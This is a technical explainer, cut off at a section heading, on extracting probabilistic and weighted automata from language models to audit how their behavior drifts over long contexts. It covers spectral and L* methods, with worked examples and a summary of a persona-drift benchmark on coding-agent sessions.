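# Approximating language models with probabilistic automata to detect drift over long contexts

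## What is a probabilistic automaton, and how could one audit drift?

A probabilistic automaton is a simple mathematical machine that generates random strings of symbols. It has a finite number of states. At each step it emits a symbol and moves to a state, with probabilities given by a short table. Researchers used such machines to model speech and text for decades before neural networks became the dominant approach.

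Modern language models do the job far better, but nobody can read their behavior off a table because it depends on billions of weights and on all the preceding text, which can be very long. One could instead build a small automaton that imitates the large model closely enough to stand in for it, and examine the automaton. Agarwal, Faizi and colleagues (2026) explain in *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* that this is useful because classical algorithms can test whether two automata are equivalent, shrink them, and verify their properties.

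Such a stand-in might reveal drift, a change in a model's behavior as the text before it grows, even though its weights stay fixed. It is still an open question whether this works in practice. There is little direct evidence, and most of the ideas the approach relies on come from work with other aims.

### From next tokens to strings

A language model takes a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words), called its context, and gives a probability to every token that might come next. These next-token distributions combine into a distribution over whole strings. The probability of a string is the product of each token's probability given the tokens before it, multiplied by the probability of stopping after the last token. Modelers represent stopping with a special end symbol.

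The course notes *Formal Aspects of Language Modeling* (Cotterell, Svete and colleagues, 2023) give an example with a three-word vocabulary. The probability is 0.4 that a sentence starts with "large", 0.4 that "language" follows "large", 0.4 that "models" follows "language", and 0.5 that the sentence ends after "models". The string "large language models" therefore has probability 0.4 × 0.4 × 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.032.

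A model's next-token probabilities can add up to 1 at every step while its probabilities for all finite strings add up to less than 1. *A Measure-Theoretic Characterization of Tight Language Models* (Du, Torroba Hennigen and colleagues, 2022) shows this with a model over two symbols. At the start, and after any *a*, the model gives 0.7 to *a*, 0.2 to *b* and 0.1 to stopping. After a *b*, only another *b* can follow. The only finite strings it can produce are therefore runs of *a*, and their probabilities add up to 0.1 / (1 − 0.7), or one third. The other two thirds of the probability goes to sequences that never end. Du and colleagues also proved that transformers, the architecture behind today's large language models, never lose probability to infinite sequences, so we can safely treat them as distributions over finite strings.

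Both toy models are bigram models, which look only at the previous symbol. More generally, an n-gram model predicts from only the last n − 1 symbols. N-gram models are easy to understand, but the number of possible histories grows quickly with n. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, a model that uses the previous two tokens must distinguish 2.5 billion histories.

### Automata and their states

A probabilistic deterministic finite automaton, or PDFA, gives up the fixed window. As Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav (2019), in *Learning Deterministic Weighted Automata with Queries and Counterexamples*, define it, a PDFA has a finite set of states, one of which is the start. Each state has its own probabilities for the next symbol and for stopping, and each symbol leads from a given state to exactly one successor. Here is one with two states over the symbols *a* and *b*:

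```
                     b 0.3
          +------------------------->+
          |                          |
start -> EVEN                       ODD
          |                          |
          +<-------------------------+
                     b 0.5

EVEN: a 0.6 (stay), end 0.1     ODD: a 0.2 (stay), end 0.3
```

We can find the probability of the string *aba* by following the arrows. From EVEN, the first *a* has probability 0.6 and leaves the machine in EVEN. The *b* has probability 0.3 and moves it to ODD. In ODD, the second *a* has probability only 0.2, and stopping has probability 0.3. The product is 0.6 × 0.3 × 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.0108.

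The machine's two states record whether the number of *b*'s so far is even or odd. The strings *a*, *bb* and *abab* all lead to EVEN, and from there every possible continuation has the same probability whichever of the three came before. A state is a summary of the past that suffices to predict the future. No n-gram model can reproduce this machine. After a single *b* and then a run of *a*'s longer than the n-gram model's window, the window contains only *a*'s, just as it would if the *b* had never occurred, but the correct probability of another *a* is 0.2 in one case and 0.6 in the other. A PDFA with two states can therefore retain one fact across a context of any length, which is a good part of the appeal of PDFAs for studying long contexts.

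A hidden Markov model, or HMM, relaxes the single-successor rule. It moves between states at random and emits a symbol at each step, but an observer sees only the symbols. After reading a string, the observer can assign a probability to each possible state, and these probabilities summarize the past. A few hidden states can therefore yield infinitely many next-symbol distributions, whereas a PDFA has at most one per state. *On Computability, Learnability and Extractability of Finite State Machines* (2020) notes that HMMs are equivalent to probabilistic automata without the single-successor rule, and that converting one into the other takes polynomial time.

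The most general member of the family is the weighted finite automaton, or WFA. It consists of a start vector *s*, one matrix *A* for each symbol, and an end vector *t*. The weight of a string is their product:

weight(x₁x₂…xₙ) = s · A(x₁) · A(x₂) · … · A(xₙ) · t

The entry in row *i* and column *j* of a symbol's matrix is the weight for emitting that symbol while moving from state *i* to state *j*. For the machine above, with EVEN first, the start vector is (1, 0) and the end vector is (0.1, 0.3). The matrix for *a* has 0.6 and 0.2 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. The matrix for *b* has 0.3 at the top right, 0.5 at the bottom left and zeros on the diagonal. Reading *aba* turns (1, 0) into (0.6, 0), then (0, 0.18), then (0, 0.036), and multiplying by the end vector gives 0.0108 again. The row vector after each symbol serves as the state.

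In a probabilistic automaton all these numbers are probabilities, while a general WFA may use any real numbers, including negative ones. *Learning rational stochastic languages* points out that a WFA can represent some distributions that no probabilistic automaton can, and that real weights can make the representation much smaller. But Weiss and colleagues prefer PDFAs, partly because the standard way of extracting a WFA may return weights that do not form a probability distribution, even when the model being studied defines one.

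A surrogate is an automaton that someone extracts from a language model or an agent, or fits to its output, to study it. It will nearly always be an approximation, since Cotterell and colleagues state that finite-state models are not sufficient for human language. An older recurrent network carries an internal state from one token to the next, much as a PDFA does, whereas a transformer uses the whole context at every step. Weiss and colleagues remark that their extraction method applies to transformers too, since it needs only the model's probabilities, but that the analogy with PDFAs does not hold for them. The states of a transformer's surrogate are best thought of as groups of histories that the auditor puts together because the model predicts nearly the same thing after each of them.

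### What counts as drift

People use the word drift for different events. A provider may change a model's weights without changing the product's name, so that the same question gets a different answer in June than in May. Ding, Yu and colleagues (2026) warn in *CONTEXTECHO* that providers can do this silently, so they list the dates when they collected their measurements. Riis (2026), in *Drift and selection in LLM text ecosystems*, uses the word for a slower process, in which rare forms disappear from public text as models learn from text that earlier models wrote.

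From here on, drift means a change in behavior as a context or episode grows, with the weights fixed. A plain language model may answer the same request differently late in a long context than it would early on. An agent, which is a language model that uses tools in a loop, may start to act differently during an episode (its run of work on a task).

Drift is harder to judge in agents than in plain language models. An experimenter can give a plain language model the same request each time and vary only what comes before it, but can't do this within an agent's episode. A coding agent may read files at the start and run tests at the end simply because the work has moved on, and a naive comparison of early and late actions would count that as drift.

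A probabilistic automaton's behavior can change during a run even though its probabilities stay fixed. For example, the leaky model of Du and colleagues mostly produces *a* early on, but at each step it may produce a *b*, after which it can never produce another *a*. By the tenth symbol, only about 4% of the strings still running can produce another *a*. Late behavior differs from early behavior because the process has moved into a state that it seldom occupied at the start. If an automaton imitates a language model well, drift should also appear as a move between states. This is an inference from how automata work, and readers need not accept it for a transformer until an automaton has been shown to imitate that transformer accurately.

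### A measured case: persona drift in coding sessions

Ding and colleagues measured fixed-weights drift without using an automaton. Their benchmark, ContextEcho, tests whether a model still talks like the assistant its developer trained, even after a long stretch of real programming work. The main experiment used one donated session with the coding agent Claude Code, which ran to 1,242 turns and 9,643 agent steps. They cut the session at 12 positions between step 100 and step 8,800. At each cut, they copied the context, asked the model an unrelated question on the copy, recorded the answer and discarded the copy, so that no question could affect a later one.

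The questions invite a personal answer, such as "What's your favorite programming language and why?" Another language model scored each answer from 0 to 3. A reply that disclaims personal preferences gets 3, and one that simply picks Python gets 0. The same model also answered each question after meaningless filler text with the same length (about 30,000 characters) and turn structure as the real session. The drift gap is the average score after filler minus the average score after the real session. A positive gap means that the real content has moved the model away from its usual manner, beyond any effect of length.

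Of 23 models from ten organizations, 17 showed a gap of at least 0.30. Among the 22 models with data at all 12 positions, the gaps ranged from −0.15 to +0.83. Models from the same company could differ widely, with Claude Haiku 4.5 at +0.83 and Claude Opus 4.1 at −0.05. Plain factual questions, such as the capital of France, gave a gap of exactly zero on 21 of the 22 models that received them, so the effect is not a general result of reading a long transcript.

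Ding and colleagues also traced when the gap appears in four of the models. Each figure below is based on 25 prompts after the real session and 25 after filler, and most are uncertain by about ±0.4.

| Agent step | Sonnet 4.5 | Sonnet 4.6 | Haiku 4.5 | Opus 4.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +0.68 | +0.04 | +0.24 | +0.08 |
| 5 | +0.44 | +0.04 | +0.64 | −0.08 |
| 25 | +0.64 | +0.68 | +0.80 | −0.08 |
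| 100 | +0.68 | +0.72 | +1.00 | −0.24 |
| 1,000 | +0.92 | +1.00 | +1.08 | +0.12 |
| 1,500 | +0.84 | +0.60 | +0.80 | −0.12 |

When the gap appears, most of it is present by step 25. Similarly, in a larger run of 57 sessions, mainly with Claude Sonnet 5, the gap was slightly smaller (by 0.041) in the last third of a session than in the first. Compaction, in which the agent's software replaces a long context with a summary, changed the gap by only −0.03 on average. Shuffled sessions and unrelated sessions moved the model about as much as the true session did. These results look more like a quick reaction to a kind of text than gradual drift.

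The size of the drift is uncertain. In the larger run, the average gap was +0.165 with the main judge, but it ranged from −0.116 to +0.166 across five judge models, so even its sign depends on the judge. The judges still gave similar rankings of which models drift more. Newer models vary as widely as old ones. In September 2026, the gap was +1.20 for Claude Opus 5, +0.16 for Claude Fable 5.1 and +0.01 for GPT-6. Because the main session came from a Claude model, most of the 23 models were reacting to another model's transcript, and whether each would drift during its own work remains untested. Ding and colleagues also say that they measured a manner of speaking and make no claim about a lasting inner persona.

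### An audit in four steps

ContextEcho can detect only changes that affect the answers to its 25 questions. An accurate surrogate would describe the probability of every string over its alphabet, including strings nobody thought to ask about. An audit using a surrogate has four steps: choosing the symbols, obtaining an automaton, bounding its error, and comparing early behavior with late behavior.

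The choice of symbols determines which changes an audit can detect. If each token is a symbol, a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens requires a WFA with 50,000 matrices, so a coarser alphabet is often more practical. For an agent, the symbols might be "reads a file", "edits a file", "runs the tests" and "asks the user". For the behavior in ContextEcho, two symbols might be enough, one for answers that disclaim preferences and one for answers that state them. The audit can't distinguish behaviors that share a symbol, so an audit of an agent's actions would miss the agent becoming ruder while taking the same actions.

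How an auditor builds the automaton depends on their access to the model. An auditor who can query the model's probabilities on chosen strings can build a PDFA from the answers, or a WFA from a Hankel matrix, a table that gives the weight of each string formed by joining a prefix and a suffix. An auditor with only logs can still fit a Markov chain to the recorded steps.

Bounding the error requires a measure of how far apart two distributions are. Total variation distance is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to any set of outcomes, and it equals half the sum of the absolute differences over single outcomes. In the two-state machine, EVEN gives 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 to *a*, *b* and stopping, and ODD gives 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3. The differences are 0.4, 0.2 and 0.2, so the distance is 0.4. At this distance, someone who sees one outcome and must guess which of the two equally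 likely states produced it can be right at most 70% of the time.

KL divergence is the average log-likelihood lost when a distribution Q is used in place of the correct distribution P, calculated as the sum over all outcomes x of P(x) · log(P(x)/Q(x)). The order matters. Using ODD's probabilities where EVEN's are correct loses 0.396 per symbol in natural logarithms, while the reverse loses 0.365. KL divergence is also infinite if the surrogate assigns zero probability to anything the model can produce, which is one reason Agarwal and colleagues use total variation (in their notation, twice its value).

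Papers don't all use "total variation distance" to mean the same thing, so the definition needs checking in each one. Weiss and colleagues use it for the largest difference in probability on any single symbol, which can be far smaller than the standard distance. For example, if one distribution is spread evenly over 100 tokens and another over 100 different tokens, their standard total variation distance is 1, the maximum, because they never produce the same token. Yet no single token's probability differs by more than 0.01. With large vocabularies, a surrogate that scores well on the single-symbol measure may therefore still be poor by the standard one.

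The error matters because it must be subtracted from any difference the audit finds. Suppose one surrogate describes early behavior and another describes late behavior, each within 0.06 of the truth in total variation. If the two surrogates are 0.30 apart, the model's behavior must have changed by at least 0.18, but if they are only 0.10 apart, it may not have changed. KL divergence does not allow this subtraction because it does not obey the triangle inequality. Useful error bounds are hard to obtain for long strings, which is where late drift occurs. The guarantee that Agarwal and colleagues derive covers strings up to a chosen length and requires longer ones to be rare. The resources their construction requires grow exponentially with that length, and they acknowledge that they have not been able to try it on real transformers.

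To compare early and late behavior, an auditor can fit a separate automaton to each and measure the distance between them, or use a single automaton and check whether late contexts reach states that early ones rarely do. Either way, the result depends on what counts as early. Ding and colleagues found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a gap of +0.68 after one step and +0.84 after 1,500, a difference well within the noise. An auditor who took the first hundred steps as the baseline would probably have judged the model stable, and only a control such as the filler text would have shown that its manner had already changed.

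## How does the spectral method extract an automaton?

The spectral method lets an auditor who can get a model's probability for any string compute a WFA using only linear algebra. It arranges the probabilities in a table, finds the few patterns that account for most of the table, and turns those patterns into the automaton's states. Researchers developed the method to learn automata from samples of strings and later used it to approximate neural networks.

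### The Hankel matrix and its rank

The table is the Hankel matrix. It has infinitely many rows and columns, one row for every possible prefix *u* and one column for every possible suffix *v*. The cell in row *u* and column *v* holds f(*uv*), the weight of the string *uv*. The weight of a string appears in several cells because the string can be split in several ways. For example, the two-state machine with states EVEN and ODD gives the string *aba* a probability of 0.0108. That number appears in row *a*, column *ba*, in row *ab*, column *a*, and in two more cells where the prefix or the suffix is empty.

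The rank of a matrix is the largest number of rows one can pick so that none is a weighted sum of the others. In the EVEN/ODD machine's matrix, the row for *a* is 0.6 times the row for the empty prefix, because both prefixes leave the machine in EVEN and it writes *a* with probability 0.6. The row for *bb* is 0.15 times the row for the empty prefix. Every prefix that leads to ODD gives a multiple of the row for *b*. The infinite matrix therefore has only two different rows, apart from scaling, so its rank is 2, which is also the machine's number of states.

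Carlyle and Paz (1971) and Fliess (1974) proved that a WFA can exactly compute a function on strings if and only if the function's Hankel matrix has finite rank (as stated in *Explaining Black Boxes on Sequential Data using Weighted Automata*, Ayache, Eyraud and Goudian, 2018). The rank is then the number of states in the smallest such WFA.

The theorem implies that some kinds of drift need far more states than others. Suppose a model repeats one letter, and its chance of stopping changes abruptly at the 1,000th letter. Its Hankel matrix has a rank of about 1,000, because an automaton has to count the letters up to the change. A gradual change may need only two states, as the worked example below shows. A transformer's Hankel matrix may well have infinite rank, in which case any WFA extracted from it is an approximation.

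### From the table to an automaton

An auditor can fill in only a finite block of the matrix, so they first choose a finite set of prefixes *u* and a finite set of suffixes *v*, both including the empty string. The auditor then computes a block H with entries f(*uv*) and, for each symbol *x*, a shifted block H(*x*) with entries f(*uxv*). An auditor with only a sample of strings can estimate the entries by counting.

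The next step is a singular value decomposition, which expresses H as a sum of rank-1 tables, ordered from largest to smallest. The size of each table is its singular value. Keeping only the *k* largest tables gives H ≈ QR, where Q has a row of *k* numbers for each prefix and R has a column of *k* numbers for each suffix.

The last step is to solve for the automaton. Balle, Quattoni and Carreras (2012), in *Local Loss Optimization in Operator Models*, give the formulas:

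start vector = (row of H for the empty prefix) · R⁺
matrix for symbol *x* = Q⁺ · H(*x*) · R⁺
end vector = Q⁺ · (column of H for the empty suffix)

The symbol ⁺ denotes the pseudo-inverse, which replaces the inverse for matrices that have none and gives the least-squares solution when a linear system has no exact solution.

*Nonlinear Weighted Finite Automata* (Li, Rabusseau and Precup, 2017) describes the procedure as a factorization followed by a regression. The factorization summarizes each prefix in *k* numbers, which are enough to recover the weight of every continuation in the block. The regression then finds, for each symbol *x*, the linear map that turns the summary of a prefix *u* into the summary of *ux*.

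Balle and colleagues proved that the resulting WFA gives every string the correct weight if the block's entries are exact and its rank equals that of the whole infinite matrix. If these conditions held, the method would be very attractive for studying long contexts, because the weights would be correct even for strings much longer than any the auditor queried.

### A worked example

Suppose a fair coin picks one of two machines that write only the letter *a*. Before each letter, the slow machine stops with probability 0.5 and the fast machine stops with probability 0.75. The probability of a string of *n* letters is

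f(n) = 0.5 · 0.5 · 0.5ⁿ + 0.5 · 0.75 · 0.25ⁿ

In this process, the chance of stopping drifts from 0.625 at the start to 0.583 after one letter and 0.508 after five. It keeps falling towards 0.5 because the longer a string gets, the more likely it is that the slow machine is generating it.

With prefixes and suffixes of zero or one letter, the two blocks are:

```
H                          H(a)
0.625      0.21875         0.21875     0.0859375
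0.21875    0.0859375       0.0859375   0.037109375
```

The singular values of H are about 0.703 and 0.008. If we keep both, every exact factorization leads to the same automaton in different coordinates, so we can take the easiest one, with Q equal to H and R equal to the identity matrix. The formulas then give:

```
start vector        matrix for a        end vector
(0.625, 0.21875)    0    -0.125         (1, 0)
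                    1     0.75
```

After *n* letters, the state vector is (f(n), f(n+1)), a pair of predictions. The matrix has eigenvalues 0.5 and 0.25, the factors by which the slow and fast machines' contributions shrink with each letter. The probabilities of the four shortest strings determine those of all the others. The entry −0.125 can't be a probability, although every string's weight is a valid probability.

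Cutting to rank 1 removes the drift completely, even though the singular value we drop is only 1.2% of the one we keep. The resulting automaton has one state and gives a string of *n* letters a weight of about 0.624 · 0.360ⁿ, so its chance of stopping is 0.64 at every step. The weights add up to 0.974, and no string's weight is wrong by more than about 0.008. But the weight of a string of ten letters is 11 times too small, and the weight of a string of 20 letters is about 290 times too small.

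Keeping a small singular value is risky too, because the pseudo-inverse divides by it and magnifies any error in the block. If we enter f(2) as 0.085 instead of 0.0859375, an error of about 1%, the eigenvalues become 0.58 and 0.29, and the weight of ten letters is 2.3 times too large. When Balle and colleagues learned 40 random automata from samples, those with small singular values were generally harder to learn. An auditor who can query exact probabilities has less noise and so can keep more states.

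### Choosing prefixes and suffixes

The guarantee for unqueried strings holds only if the block has the same rank as the function. For a function of rank *r*, some block with *r* prefixes and *r* suffixes always meets this condition, but an auditor doesn't know in advance which one. For the EVEN/ODD machine, a block whose prefixes are the empty string, *a* and *aa* has rank 1 whatever the suffixes, because all three prefixes lead to EVEN. An automaton extracted from this block would have one state and could not represent ODD.

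Balle and colleagues proved that choosing prefixes and suffixes at random works in principle. Their procedure draws strings from a distribution that gives every string nonzero probability, cuts each string at a random point, and adds the first piece to the prefixes and the second to the suffixes. With enough strings, the block has full rank with probability arbitrarily close to 1. The number of strings required depends on how evenly the sampled prefixes cover the automaton's state space, and it can be very large if the process seldom visits some state.

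They also tested the effect of block size on 39,832 English sentences, each represented as a sequence drawn from 12 part-of-speech tags (noun, verb and so on). Increasing the number of random prefixes and suffixes from 12 to 500 lowered the error rate from 65.1% to 61.3%. Expectation–maximization, an older method that improves a model step by step, reached 57.9% with 100 states but took about 100 times as long to train as the spectral method.

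An audit of drift needs long prefixes. If a model's behavior changes after 5,000 tokens and the longest prefix has 50, no row of the block will reflect the change. But long prefixes can make the block very large. Ayache and colleagues, for example, add every prefix of each string they sample, so a single string of 5,000 tokens would contribute 5,001 rows. A large vocabulary makes coverage harder still. *Weighted Automata Extraction and Explanation of Recurrent Neural Networks* (2023) notes that in natural language tasks the transitions recovered from a finite dataset are sparse, partly because the alphabet is so large.

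### Extraction from recurrent networks

Ayache and colleagues tested the spectral method on trained neural networks, using only the networks' outputs. Most of their data came from PAutomaC, a competition with 48 artificial problems, each consisting of strings generated by a hidden Markov model or another probabilistic automaton. The alphabets had 4 to 23 symbols, and the source machines had 6 to 73 states. The team trained a recurrent network on each problem's 20,000 or 100,000 strings and then extracted WFAs from it. They built the prefixes and suffixes by sampling symbols uniformly at random, and tried ranks from 1 to 100 and blocks of up to 1,400 by 1,400.

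Their main measure was perplexity, a score for how badly a model predicts a set of strings. They divided the network's perplexity by the automaton's, so a ratio of 1 means the two predict equally well. On the test strings, the ratio was close to 1 for all but two problems, where it was 0.37 and 0.75. They also scored how well the automaton ranked the five most likely next symbols, and on about 70% of the problems it scored above 0.8 out of a perfect 1. Small automata often sufficed, and on some problems an automaton with 25 states did nearly as well as any larger one.

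They also used two real datasets, one of English verbs spelled out in characters (33 symbols) and one of fuel readings from trucks (18 symbols). On the truck data, the automata reached a perplexity of about 1.35 or better, where the best possible was 1.25. On the verbs, doubling the block from 400 by 400 to 800 by 800 clearly improved the ranking of next symbols, so the smaller blocks had left out useful information.

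These results are encouraging, but the evaluation somewhat favors the method. For each problem, Ayache and colleagues report results for the rank and block size that scored best on the evaluation strings. The artificial problems also suit a WFA, which can represent each source machine exactly, so a network that has learned its source well is easy to imitate. This advantage does not carry over to human language. The experiments also did not examine whether accuracy fell as strings got longer.

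Rabusseau, Li and Precup (2018) proved in *Connecting Weighted Automata and Recurrent Neural Networks through Spectral Learning* that WFAs with *n* states and linear second-order recurrent networks with *n* hidden units can compute exactly the same functions on strings. In a second-order network, the new internal state depends on products of the old state's entries and the input's entries. If the network applies no nonlinear function afterwards, each input symbol multiplies the state by a matrix, as in a WFA. The networks in Ayache and colleagues' experiments are nonlinear, so the theorem does not cover them.

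Rabusseau and colleagues also extended the spectral method to inputs that are vectors of real numbers. They tested it on two toy problems, including recovering a random linear network with five hidden units using between 20 and 20,000 examples. Given enough examples, the method found the right function even when the outputs were noisy. Setting the rank too high only increased the number of examples needed, but when they set it too low, none of the methods they tried learned the function. The training sequences had up to five steps and the test sequences had six, so the experiment provides almost no evidence about long sequences.

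### Negative weights

A WFA can give a string a negative weight. A two-state example in Balle, Panangaden and Precup (2015), *A Canonical Form for Weighted Automata and Applications to Approximate Minimization*, assigns 1/3 to the empty string, 1/9 to *a* and −1/9 to *b*. Ayache and colleagues explain that extraction can produce such automata when the block lacks full rank, when the true rank is infinite, or when the entries are too noisy. An auditor of a large language model should expect at least one of these conditions.

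The problem was common in their experiments. On PAutomaC problem 34, the automaton with the best perplexity had 96 states and a ratio of 0.999, yet it gave negative weights to 41% of the test strings. No automaton they extracted for that problem scored above 0.574 at ranking next symbols. Changing the rank does not reliably fix the negative weights. As the rank increased, the share of negative weights fell to about 10% on one problem but rose above 40% on the truck data.

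Perplexity requires a logarithm, so Ayache and colleagues replaced every negative weight with 10⁻³⁰. Their formula multiplies each string's logarithm by the string's probability, so a mistake on an improbable string barely changes the score, even with a replacement value this small. They conclude that the negative weights fell on very improbable strings, for which zero is a good approximation. That is reasonable for each string alone, but improbable strings can together make up a large part of a distribution. Nearly every long string is improbable, so this measure is least sensitive where late drift would appear.

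An auditor could instead work one symbol at a time, setting negative next-symbol probabilities to zero and rescaling the others to add up to 1. This gives a proper distribution at each step as long as some probability is positive. However, the result of either repair is generally not a WFA, so the classical algorithms for comparing and shrinking WFAs don't apply to it. Larger blocks and more exact entries address the cause of the negative probabilities, though they can't help if the true rank is infinite. The PDFAs that Weiss and colleagues prefer never produce negative probabilities.

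### Reducing an automaton to fewer states

Auditors want automata small enough to read. The obvious way to get one, cutting the singular value decomposition at a low rank, usually doesn't produce a Hankel matrix, even though it gives the closest matrix of that rank. In the worked example, cutting the infinite matrix this way gives the string *aa* a weight of 0.089 in the row for the empty prefix and 0.079 in the row for *a*, but an automaton must give each string a single weight.

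Balle and colleagues (2015) change the form of the automaton before removing states. They start from a known WFA with *n* states and compute the singular values of its infinite Hankel matrix from two *n*-by-*n* matrices, without writing out the infinite one. They then change coordinates so that each state corresponds to one singular value, and call the result a singular value automaton. The weight of a transition between two of its states is at most the square root of the ratio of the smaller singular value to the larger. The method deletes the states with small singular values because they connect only weakly to the states with large ones.

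The paper proves that the sum of squared errors over all strings is at most a constant times the square root of the sum of the deleted singular values. The constant depends only on the function and is the same for every WFA that computes it. The remaining automaton is not necessarily the best one of its size. The method works for any finite alphabet, but the computation grows with the sixth power of the number of states. The paper contains no experiments.

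In *Extracting Weighted Automata for Approximate Minimization in Language Modelling*, Lacroce, Panangaden and Rabusseau (2021) look for the best *k*-state approximation to a language model rather than to a known automaton. They measure error by the spectral norm, which is the largest singular value of the difference between the model's Hankel matrix and the automaton's. No automaton with *k* states can have an error smaller than the (*k* + 1)th largest singular value of the model's matrix. For alphabets with one letter, Adamyan, Arov and Krein's 1971 theorem shows that some automaton with *k* states achieves exactly this error.

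Lacroce and colleagues' algorithm queries the model on strings of up to *n* letters, treats longer strings as having probability zero, and constructs the best *k*-state automaton for the shortened table. They proved that the automaton's error exceeds the minimum by at most twice the total probability of the omitted strings. In the worked example, querying up to ten letters omits strings with a total probability of 0.00024, which adds at most 0.0005 to a minimum error of 0.015. The algorithm needs only string probabilities, so it would apply to both transformers and recurrent networks, but they did not run it on either.

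The table compares all three ways of reducing the worked example to one state. For the method of Lacroce and colleagues, it shows the limit in which no strings are left out.

| Automaton | Weight of *n* letters | Total weight | Chance of stopping | Weight of 10 letters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original, two states | f(n) | 1 | 0.625, falling to 0.5 | 0.000244 |
| Rank-1 cut of the 2-by-2 block | 0.624 · 0.360ⁿ | 0.974 | 0.640 | 0.000023 |
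| Singular value automaton, cut | 0.623 · 0.363ⁿ | 0.979 | 0.637 | 0.000025 |
| Best in spectral norm | 0.620 · 0.370ⁿ | 0.984 | 0.630 | 0.000030 |

Even the best one-state automaton gives a string of ten letters an eighth of its true probability. Like any one-state automaton, it also has a constant chance of stopping, but this flaw adds little to the error in the spectral norm because long strings have so little probability. An auditor looking for drift therefore needs to check the surrogate's predictions after long prefixes separately, even if its overall error is small.

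The restriction to one letter is severe, because two models with one letter can differ only in when they stop. An auditor could use such a model to study how many steps an agent takes before finishing, but not which steps it takes. The restriction is necessary because a one-letter string is determined by its length, and joining two strings adds their lengths. This makes it possible to translate Hankel matrices into functions of a complex variable. The translation fails with two letters, because *ab* and *ba* are different strings with the same length.

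Lacroce, Panangaden and Rabusseau (2022), in *Towards an AAK Theory Approach to Approximate Minimization in the Multi-Letter Case*, tried to lift the restriction by restating the problem for larger alphabets, using a branch of operator theory in which the order of multiplication matters. A 2003 theorem by Popescu guarantees that a best approximation exists in that setting, but its proof does not show how to construct one. Lacroce and colleagues described the construction as an open problem in 2022.

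## How do query methods extract an automaton?

A query method works in rounds. In each round, it proposes an automaton, compares it with the model, and uses any disagreement to decide which strings to query next. The spectral method instead fills in a table once and computes an automaton from it. A query method can produce a PDFA, which never has the negative weights that often result from spectral extraction.

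### Angluin's L*

Query methods go back to L*, an algorithm Dana Angluin published in 1987. L* learns a deterministic finite automaton, which has states and transitions like a PDFA but only accepts or rejects each string. It uses two kinds of query. A membership query checks whether a given string belongs to the hidden language. An equivalence query checks whether a proposed automaton matches that language and, if it doesn't, returns a counterexample, which is a string the automaton wrongly accepts or rejects.

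The learner records the answers in a table with prefixes as rows and suffixes as columns. Suppose the hidden language consists of the strings with an even number of *b*'s. The learner starts with the empty prefix and the empty suffix, for which the answer is yes, and then extends the prefix by each symbol. The answer for *a* is yes, which matches the existing row, but the answer for *b* is no, so *b* becomes a new row. Extending *b* gives no for *ba* and yes for *bb*, both of which match existing rows. Each distinct row becomes a state, and the resulting two-state automaton is correct.

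Before proposing an automaton, the learner makes sure the table is closed and consistent. A table is closed if extending any row by one symbol gives a row that matches an existing one. If it isn't, the learner adds the missing row. A table is consistent if any two matching rows still match after adding the same symbol to both. If it isn't, the learner adds a suffix that tells the two prefixes apart. When the learner receives a counterexample, it adds the counterexample and all its prefixes as rows.

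Daviaud and Johnson (2023) explain in *Feasibility of Learning Weighted Automata on a Semiring* that L* finds the smallest correct automaton with a number of queries polynomial in the automaton's size and the length of the counterexamples. *A Verified Implementation of the L\*-Algorithm in Lean* (2026) gives a computer-checked proof of the algorithm.

Membership queries alone are not enough to identify an automaton. *Canonical Algebraic Generators in Automata Learning* (2023) credits this result to Moore, and adds that Angluin showed they are enough if the learner knows the number of states in advance, though it needs exponentially many queries in the worst case. However many strings the learner has checked, a larger automaton could agree on all of them and behave differently on longer contexts. An equivalence query would rule this out, but there is no general way to answer one exactly for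 a neural network.

### A tolerance for neural networks

One could apply L* to a language model by treating each next-token distribution as a separate answer, in place of yes and no. This works if the model has only a few different distributions. But Weiss and colleagues point out that a recurrent network can reach an unbounded number of internal states, and so produce an unbounded number of distributions. Hardly any two rows would then match exactly, and the learner would add states forever.

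They solve this with a tolerance *t*. Two rows match, or are *t*-equal, if every pair of corresponding entries differs by at most *t*. They used *t* = 0.1 in most experiments.

Weiss and colleagues also changed the table's entries. A Hankel matrix holds the probabilities of whole strings, which shrink towards zero as strings get longer, so with a tolerance of 0.1 nearly all long prefixes would match. Their table instead holds the probability of each string's last symbol, given everything before it. In the EVEN/ODD machine, the row for a prefix of 1,000 symbols then starts with 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 or with 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3, just as it does for a prefix of one symbol. This helps in studying drift, because a change that occurs after 5,000 tokens appears in the table at full size.

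The paper works through an example with a small PDFA over *a* and *b*. The learner first proposes two states, and the counterexample *aaa* refutes this. It then proposes three states, and *bb* refutes that. The table now looks like this, apart from a column for the probability of stopping, which is whatever *a* and *b* leave over:

| Prefix | *a* | *b* | *aa* | *ba* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| empty | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.7 | 0.5 |
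| *a* | 0.7 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| *aa* | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| *aaa* | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| *b* | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.7 |
| *bb* | 0.7 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The column *aa* gives the probability of a second *a* after the prefix and a first *a*. The learner added this column because the empty prefix and the prefix *aa* had identical next-symbol probabilities, but after one more *a*, the probability of another *a* was 0.7 for one prefix and 0.5 for the other.

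The next step is to group matching rows into states. This grouping can be ambiguous because matching within a tolerance is not transitive. The row for *aaa* is within 0.1 of the rows for the empty prefix, *aa* and *b*, but no two of those three rows match each other, so *aaa* could be grouped with any one of them.

Weiss and colleagues group the rows in four steps. They begin with a standard clustering algorithm, which may put all four of these prefixes together. They then split any cluster whose members lead to different clusters on the same symbol, because each PDFA state can have only one successor per symbol. Next they split clusters until the members of each are *t*-equal, and finally they repeat the check on successors. Each state's probabilities are the average over its prefixes, weighted by how likely the model is to produce each prefix. In the example this gives four states: the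 empty prefix alone, *b* alone, *a* with *bb*, and *aa* with *aaa*. The resulting PDFA differs from the original, but all its next-symbol probabilities are within 0.1 of the original's.

### What the tolerance does to gradual drift

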